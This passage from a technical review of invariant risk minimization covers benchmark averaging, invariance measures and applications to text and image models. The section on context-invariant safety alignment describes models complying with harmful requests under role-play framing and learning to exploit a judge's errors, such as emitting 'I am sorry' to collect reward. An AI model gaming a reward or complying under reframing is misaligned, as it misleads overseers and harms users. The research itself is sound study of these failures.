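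The large gains on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds may come from how batches were sampled rather than from the penalty. IRM trained on batches with equal numbers of pictures from each environment, while ERM drew its batches at random from the pooled data. In an early trial of one version of eX2L on Waterbirds, worst-group validation accuracy rose from 18% to 86% when Medina and colleagues switched from random batches to batches with equal numbers from every group. All five methods that used environment-balanced batches scored between 84.4% and 85.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds, with IRM the lowest.

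The hard version of Spawrious shows that a changed background is not always a favourable test for IRM. Each breed appears with two backgrounds in training and with others in testing. If a breed keeps the same two backgrounds in every training environment, its link to them is invariant across those environments, so IRM would not penalise a predictor for relying on it. This could explain why IRM failed to improve on ERM, but not why it did 20 points worse on the worst group.

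Natural shifts have given smaller and less consistent differences. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) predicted harmful twisting vibrations of a drill from one minute of surface measurements. They tested their models on wells that supplied no training data. IRM improved on the baseline by 8%, and domain-adversarial training by 10%. Overall, detection of severe vibrations rose from 20% to 60%, which matters more to a drilling crew than the average error.

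The other recent evidence is less favourable to IRM. It did slightly worse than ERM on PACS in the 2025 extrapolation study and on two graph datasets in Zhang, DeMilt and colleagues' 2026 experiments. On tabular data, the 2025 comparison of learned penalty weights did not include ERM, but Lin and colleagues had earlier found that IRM and ERM did about equally well at predicting house prices.

### Reading an average over several datasets

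Artificial tests are usually built to reverse or remove the relation between a feature and the label. In natural data, a new hospital or camera location may weaken such a relation or change the mix of inputs, but it seldom makes a helpful feature indicate the wrong label in 90% of cases. A method that discards the feature then loses accuracy without preventing a severe failure.

An average over both kinds of test depends heavily on how many of each it includes. When the test environment guided the choice of model in DomainBed, IRM trailed ERM by an average of 1.8 points over all seven datasets. Without the two artificial datasets, it trailed by 4.4 points, because its lead of almost 10 points on Colored MNIST no longer offset its lower accuracy on the photographs and drawings. In the 2023 batch-size study, too, IRMv1 was far ahead of ERM only on the datasets with added spurious features.

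Averages within a dataset can also mislead. ERM's 51.5% on Colored MNIST is the mean of 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%, so the average is close to chance although none of the three results is. In the first two tests, the training data included the reversed environment, so ERM was trained on evidence that colour was unreliable.

Differences of a point or two in average accuracy are weak evidence that one method is better. When models were selected using the test environment, IRM averaged 69.2% to ERM's 68.9% in the 2020 version of DomainBed, but 66.9% to ERM's 68.7% in the published version. About half of the fall in IRM's average came from DomainNet, where its accuracy dropped from 36.0% to 28.0%, with a standard error of 5.1 points.

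### Measuring invariance directly

Accuracy in a new environment depends on both how invariant the model is and how much useful information it extracts. Three measures are meant to isolate invariance. Each needs labelled examples not used in training, because a network that has memorised its training data can look invariant on that data.

#### Label frequencies at a given output

To check whether a two-class model is invariant, one can sort each environment's examples into bins by predicted probability and compare the share of positive labels in each bin across environments. The shares should match if the model is invariant. The colour-only model on Colored MNIST outputs either 0.85 or 0.15. In the upper bin, 90% of the pictures from one training environment have positive labels, compared with 80% from the other. For a shape-only model, the figure is 75% in both.

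This can also detect the predictor that IRMv1 wrongly accepts in Kamath and colleagues' two-bit example, because examples with the same output have different label frequencies in the two training environments.

Small bins produce false alarms. If the true frequency is 75% in both environments and a bin holds 100 examples from each, the observed frequencies will typically differ by about 6 points by chance. With 1,000 examples from each, the typical difference is about 2 points. The test can also miss a violation if a bin contains several kinds of input whose differences between environments cancel out.

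#### Refitting the last layer

The gap that environment-aware adversaries use during training can also measure a finished model. An evaluator freezes the representation, fits one last layer on data from all the environments and a separate last layer for each environment, then compares their losses on fresh examples.

The comparison has to use the loss, because accuracy may not change. Refitting the colour-only model leaves its accuracy at 90% and 80%, since it still follows colour in both environments, but lowers its average cross-entropy from 0.423 to 0.413. With 900 fresh pictures from each environment, that difference is about three times its standard error.

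The gap is far larger in the reversed test environment, where the original colour-only classifier has a cross-entropy of 1.72 and refitting lowers it to 0.33. A small gap between training environments is therefore weak evidence of how large the gap will be in a new environment that differs more. Rosenfeld and colleagues' contrived predictor, which behaves like ERM only on unfamiliar inputs, would pass almost any check on the training environments.

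#### CRIC

Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, proposed a single score for comparing representations. For two environments e and e′, it takes the expected label given Φ in e′ and averages it over the inputs found in e. To do this with data from e′, it gives more weight to inputs that are more common in e. Call the result q_Φ(e, e′). If Φ is invariant, this equals q_Φ(e, e), which is simply the average label in e. The score is

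CRIC(Φ) = Σ (q_Φ(e, e′) − q_Φ(e, e))² / Σ (q_X(e, e′) − q_X(e, e))²

where both sums run over all pairs of environments and q_X is the same quantity for the raw input. ERM scores 1 by construction, and lower scores are meant to indicate more invariance. On data about American shares, with each year as an environment, IRMv1 scored 0.17 on the training years and 0.36 on the test years. V-REx scored 0.02 and 0.14.

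Tang and Liu acknowledge that a constant representation scores a perfect 0, so they advise reporting CRIC alongside accuracy. More seriously, the score compares only averages. For the colour-only model, the expected label is 0.9 for red and 0.1 for green in one environment, and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other. If both colours are equally common, both environments average 0.5, so CRIC detects no difference.

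A second problem is that they estimate the score using the predictions of one shared classifier in place of the expected label in each environment. Reweighting any fixed function from e′ to e gives its average in e, so with enough data and correct weights, both sums approach zero for every predictor, including ERM. The reported scores would then reflect sampling error and errors in the estimated weights, and a model whose outputs vary little would score well. In Tang and Liu's simulations every variable averages zero, so the true value of the ratio is 0/0. Fitting a separate classifier for each environment would avoid the second problem, but comparing these classifiers' losses, as in the refitting test, is simpler and also avoids the first.

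### A procedure for comparing a model with ERM

The following procedure tests whether a trained model is more invariant than an ERM baseline:

1. **Divide the environments before training.** Use at least two for training, one for choosing settings and, if possible, three for the final test. With only four environments, keep one for the test and repeat the comparison with the roles exchanged. Choose settings in an environment where the suspected spurious relation is weak or reversed, if there is one.
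2. **Treat the baseline equally.** Give both methods the same network, pretraining, data augmentation and way of drawing batches. Try the same number of settings for each, such as DomainBed's 20, and use the same rule to choose among them.
3. **Train each chosen setting ten times.** Use a new random start and a new split of the data each time, but share the splits between the two methods. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, as IRM's worst-group accuracy did on Waterbirds, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2.4 points with three runs each and 1.3 with ten.
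4. **Measure invariance on fresh data.** For every run, compare the label frequencies at each output and refit the last layer in each environment. Include the test environments, using half of their labelled examples for refitting and the other half for scoring. Do this only after fixing the model and its settings.
5. **Require both invariance and accuracy.** Count the model as more invariant if its refitting gap is smaller than ERM's by at least twice the standard error of the difference, the label frequencies agree with that result, and the model clearly beats a constant prediction in every test environment. Whether it is also more *useful* than ERM depends on its accuracy or loss there.
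6. **Report every environment separately.** Give the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs, the worst environment's result, and the data used for choosing. If the test environment influenced any choice, label the result as test-selected and compare it only with a baseline chosen in the same way.

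## Applying invariance training to language and vision-language models

In language data, an environment can be a source of text, such as an encyclopedia or a forum, or a way of phrasing a request. For captioned pictures, it can be the setting or style of the image. Groups of annotators could also serve as environments, since a word that raises one group's ratings of a comment and lowers another's has no invariant relation to the rating. But if the groups apply different standards, the process that produces the labels differs between environments, and IRM may leave the predictor with no useful features.

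Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, give an example of how a text's source can mislead a classifier. One hospital selects notes that mention drug abuse, while another supplies a more ordinary sample. A classifier can learn to predict drug abuse from the first hospital's acronyms, and will predict it too often once that hospital sends ordinary notes. Tan and colleagues built a toolkit with nineteen training methods, including IRM, to study such changes. They found that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data, for instance by resampling, remained a strong baseline.

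### A separate output head for each source

*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) adapted the ensemble game to language models. Each source of text has its own output head, which turns the network's internal features into a score for every possible word. The game follows the original rules, except that each source's turn also updates the rest of the network, which all the heads share.

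This method is meant to enforce IRM's actual constraint, but it does so only if the game reaches an equilibrium. Peyrard and colleagues write that the game does reach one, although no theorem guarantees this for neural networks.

The experiments used two small existing models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which were trained further to fill in missing words. In the first experiment, the two environments were clean Wikipedia text and Wikipedia pages full of HTML code. In the second, they were ordinary text and text with the gendered words swapped, so that "he" became "she". The third used eleven domains, including patents, subtitles and legal documents, and tested the models both on these and on new domains.

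The table gives the DistilBERT results. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the missing word, and the bias score runs from 0, for no preference between a male and a female word, to 1. Lower is better for both. The ensemble in the middle column uses the same heads and the same schedule of turns, but every batch updates all of its heads.

| Test | Ordinary training | Ensemble without the game | Invariant language modelling |
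|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on clean text, after training with HTML | 4.71 | 4.66 | 4.43 |
| Gender bias, swapped text a quarter as large | 0.372 | 0.322 | 0.309 |
| Gender bias, environments equally large | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.309 |
| Perplexity on familiar domains | 26.0 | 22.3 | 20.3 |
| Perplexity on new domains | 31.5 | 32.8 | 30.3 |

When the two gender environments were equally large, their correlations cancelled in the pooled data and the game had no advantage. The game helped when the swapped text was scarce. Some of that gain probably came from training on the environments in turn, which gives a small environment as many updates as a large one. On RoBERTa, the ensemble without the game did about as well in the unbalanced case, with a bias of 0.291, compared with 0.290 for the game and 0.317 for ordinary training.

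The results on varied domains are also hard to attribute to invariance. Perplexity fell by 22% on familiar domains but only 4% on new ones, whereas a method that discards spurious features would normally lose some accuracy on familiar data.

### Natural language inference

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRMv1 on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Standard datasets contain shortcuts. For example, pairs whose second sentence contains a negation are often labelled contradictions, so a model can do well without comparing the two sentences.

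They began with an artificial task on short strings of letters, where IRM ignored the shortcut completely and reached 100% test accuracy, while ERM scored 0%. Next they added artificial markers to real sentence pairs. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, when they fine-tuned it on these data:

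| Markers that match the label in the test | ERM | IRM | Trained without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

IRM reduced but did not eliminate the model's reliance on the marker. The gain over ERM was small partly because ERM also learned to use the sentences, since they alone were enough for about 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the marker.

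The last experiments used shortcuts already present in the data. To build environments, Dranker and colleagues trained a model that saw only the second sentence. They sampled the data so that, among examples with a clear shortcut, this model was right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on examples where the shortcut misled, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% where the shortcut helped. Human annotators disagreed more about the misleading examples, which limits how well any method could do on them.

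IRM tended to beat ERM only when the shortcut was common, its correlation with the label was strong and the training set was large. With the artificial markers, IRM matched or beat ERM at every training size, but with a shortcut based on words shared by the two sentences, it beat ERM only at the largest. On the smaller natural datasets, some runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy even in training, much like the trap at zero. On two outside test sets designed to expose shortcuts, IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

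### Different kinds of shortcut in text classification

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, reported much larger gains with IRMv1. They asked whether it matters how a shortcut arises, and compared three mechanisms:

- **Label-generated:** the label determines which extra word appears in the text, much as it determines the colour in Colored MNIST.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influences both the label and the extra word.
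- **Selection bias:** the dataset contains too many examples in which some trait of the text agrees with the label.

Each shortcut was more reliable in one training environment than in the other, and reversed in the test. The three tasks were to judge whether a book review was helpful, to sort news articles into four topics and to tell thrillers from romances by their plots. The table gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRM:

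| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM outperformed ERM in all nine cases, so its success did not depend on one kind of shortcut. On data like the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM, so selecting by validation accuracy would have meant choosing ERM every time. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the two environments more alike, IRM often still outperformed ERM, even with only a small difference left between them.

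Grunenwald and colleagues' design suited IRM better than the 2021 study's did. They kept DistilBERT fixed and trained only one linear layer on top of it, which leaves little capacity for memorising examples. For the label-generated shortcut, they also changed 20% of the labels at random, which weakened the genuine signal. Their results are therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning a whole language model.

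They also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies. In one training environment 99% of people had the gender typical of their profession, and in the other 80% did. The test data reversed this pattern. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The worst pair was attorneys and paralegals, for which accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly below chance.

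In a third test, they inserted the names of two actors into 5% of film reviews, one mostly in positive reviews and the other mostly in negative ones. When the name was misleading, a strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1%. But on reviews with no inserted name, it lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.6%. A penalty ten times weaker kept overall accuracy slightly above ERM's but reduced the dependence on names much less.

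### Different framings of the same request

A language model may refuse a harmful request when the user asks directly but comply when the same request is part of a role-play. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats these framings as environments. A program can check the answers in some framings, such as multiple-choice questions. In open-ended framings, another language model has to judge the answer, and training may teach the model being trained to exploit the judge's mistakes.

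This difference causes a problem for V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks. Suppose the risk is 0.1 on the checkable version and 0.5 on the open-ended one. Training can remove the variance by improving the second or by making the first worse. Wang and colleagues' method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), allows only the open-ended risk to move. Its penalty is

Σ (R_c − R_anchor)², summing over the open-ended framings c

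R_anchor is the risk on the checkable version. Training treats it as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient. The penalty also discourages open-ended answers that score better than the checkable ones, on the assumption that such scores come from fooling the judge.

AIR requires only equal average performance across framings and does not impose IRM's constraint. A model could therefore satisfy AIR while using different features in each framing.

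Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, with reinforcement learning on safety, moral and mathematical questions. The table shows how often the model answered every version of a question correctly. All three methods used the same mixture of framings for training, and a different procedure generated the new framings.

| Questions | Framings | No penalty | V-REx | AIR |
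|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Familiar | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Safety | New | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral | Familiar | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Moral | New | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Mathematics | New | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

On average, AIR gained 12.7 points on familiar framings and 33.5 on new ones. Most of the harm from V-REx was on the safety and moral questions, where checkable and open-ended rewards differ most in reliability.

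In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that rewarded any answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". The model trained without AIR learned to produce the phrase but did badly when a stricter judge assessed its answers, while the model trained with AIR earned the same reward and also did well with the stricter judge. The safety questions came from a collection of harmful requests, so these scores do not measure whether the model also became more likely to refuse harmless ones.

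### Removing the context from image captions

CLIP is a vision-language model that learns from pictures and their captions. It turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for matching pairs. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues, in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, continued training CLIP on both original and edited captions. They used a language model to list object words and context words, then deleted the context words from the captions. "A sketch of a dog in the forest" would become something like "a dog". They also swapped captions between pictures of the same kind of object.

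The CLIP-IRM paper proves that the method's objective is equivalent to IRM's, but only under strong assumptions. The features must separate cleanly into object and context, and one step of the proof assumes that the loss in every environment approaches zero. If a single predictor can reach zero loss in every environment, it is already optimal in each one, and ERM could find it too. In practice, the method encourages pictures of the same object to match the same text whatever the context. This is a looser consistency than IRM's, since the method never compares the best classifiers for different environments.

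The fairest comparison is with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 83.3% on VLCS and from 87.6% to 91.8% on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts. On PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, it rose by 0.5 to 2.2 points. But Chen and colleagues took some of their context words, such as "sketch" and "quickdraw", from the benchmarks' names for their environments, and matched their object words to the benchmarks' categories. The test environments were therefore not really unknown. A smaller version of CLIP-IRM scored below the plain CLIP model on four of the five benchmarks.

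They also used CLIP-IRM to reward a vision-language model for reasoning steps that matched the picture. Average accuracy on unfamiliar test sets was 58.8%, compared with 57.2% for the same training without this reward. When they left the context words in, accuracy was 52.9%.

### Whether scale makes invariance training unnecessary

Developers of large models mostly train them by ERM on vast mixed datasets. Some argue that such models will keep relying on unstable relations, however much data they are trained on. Suppose that in a sunny town half of the people wearing shorts buy ice cream, but in a cloudy town only a tenth do. A model trained on equal numbers of shorts-wearers from each town, with no way to tell the towns apart, will predict 30%, which is wrong in both. More data from the same towns would not help. Adding data from the town where the model will be used would not be enough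 either, because data from the other towns would still affect the average.

The main reply is that a large model often *can* tell the towns apart. Text contains many clues to where it came from, so varied data can supply environments without labels. When Peyrard and colleagues trained on English and Farsi as two environments, perplexity fell from 14.6 to 6.4, perhaps because the network recognised each language and treated it separately. But recognising the source also misleads the classifier in the hospital example, because the relation between source and label later changes.

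CLIP's results are evidence that scale helps models generalise across environments. Without any invariance training, CLIP averaged 84.4% on the five image benchmarks. Smaller models trained on the benchmarks' own data averaged 71.8% with ERM and 71.6% with IRM. However, sketches and clip art are common on the web, so CLIP had probably seen similar pictures. Gairola and colleagues found that larger vision models depended less on context, but that more pretraining data did not reduce this dependence.

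Wang and colleagues' results suggest that training on many framings is not always enough by itself. Their model trained this way, without a penalty, handled all the new versions of a safety question only 13.7% of the time. Much larger models were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, answered 85% of the safety prompts correctly but got every version right for only 26% of the questions. Ordinary errors could explain some of this gap, because a model with 85% accuracy would answer eight independent prompts all correctly only 27% of the time.

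In Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments, ERM and IRM trained the last layer on the same pretrained features. On book reviews with a label-generated shortcut, ERM reached 11.7% and IRM reached 67.2%. The features contained the information needed for a better classifier, but ordinary training of the last layer with ERM did not use it.

Unstable relations matter more when a model acts on its predictions. The number of people wearing shorts may predict ice-cream sales well, but handing out shorts will not increase those sales. A language model might avoid this mistake because its training text includes many explanations of cause and effect, from everyday advice to scientific papers. It might also learn from the results of its own actions, although further ordinary training could replace one unstable relation with another. The experiments above do not show whether models learn to avoid the mistake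 in either way, because they measure predictions and answers, not the effects of actions.
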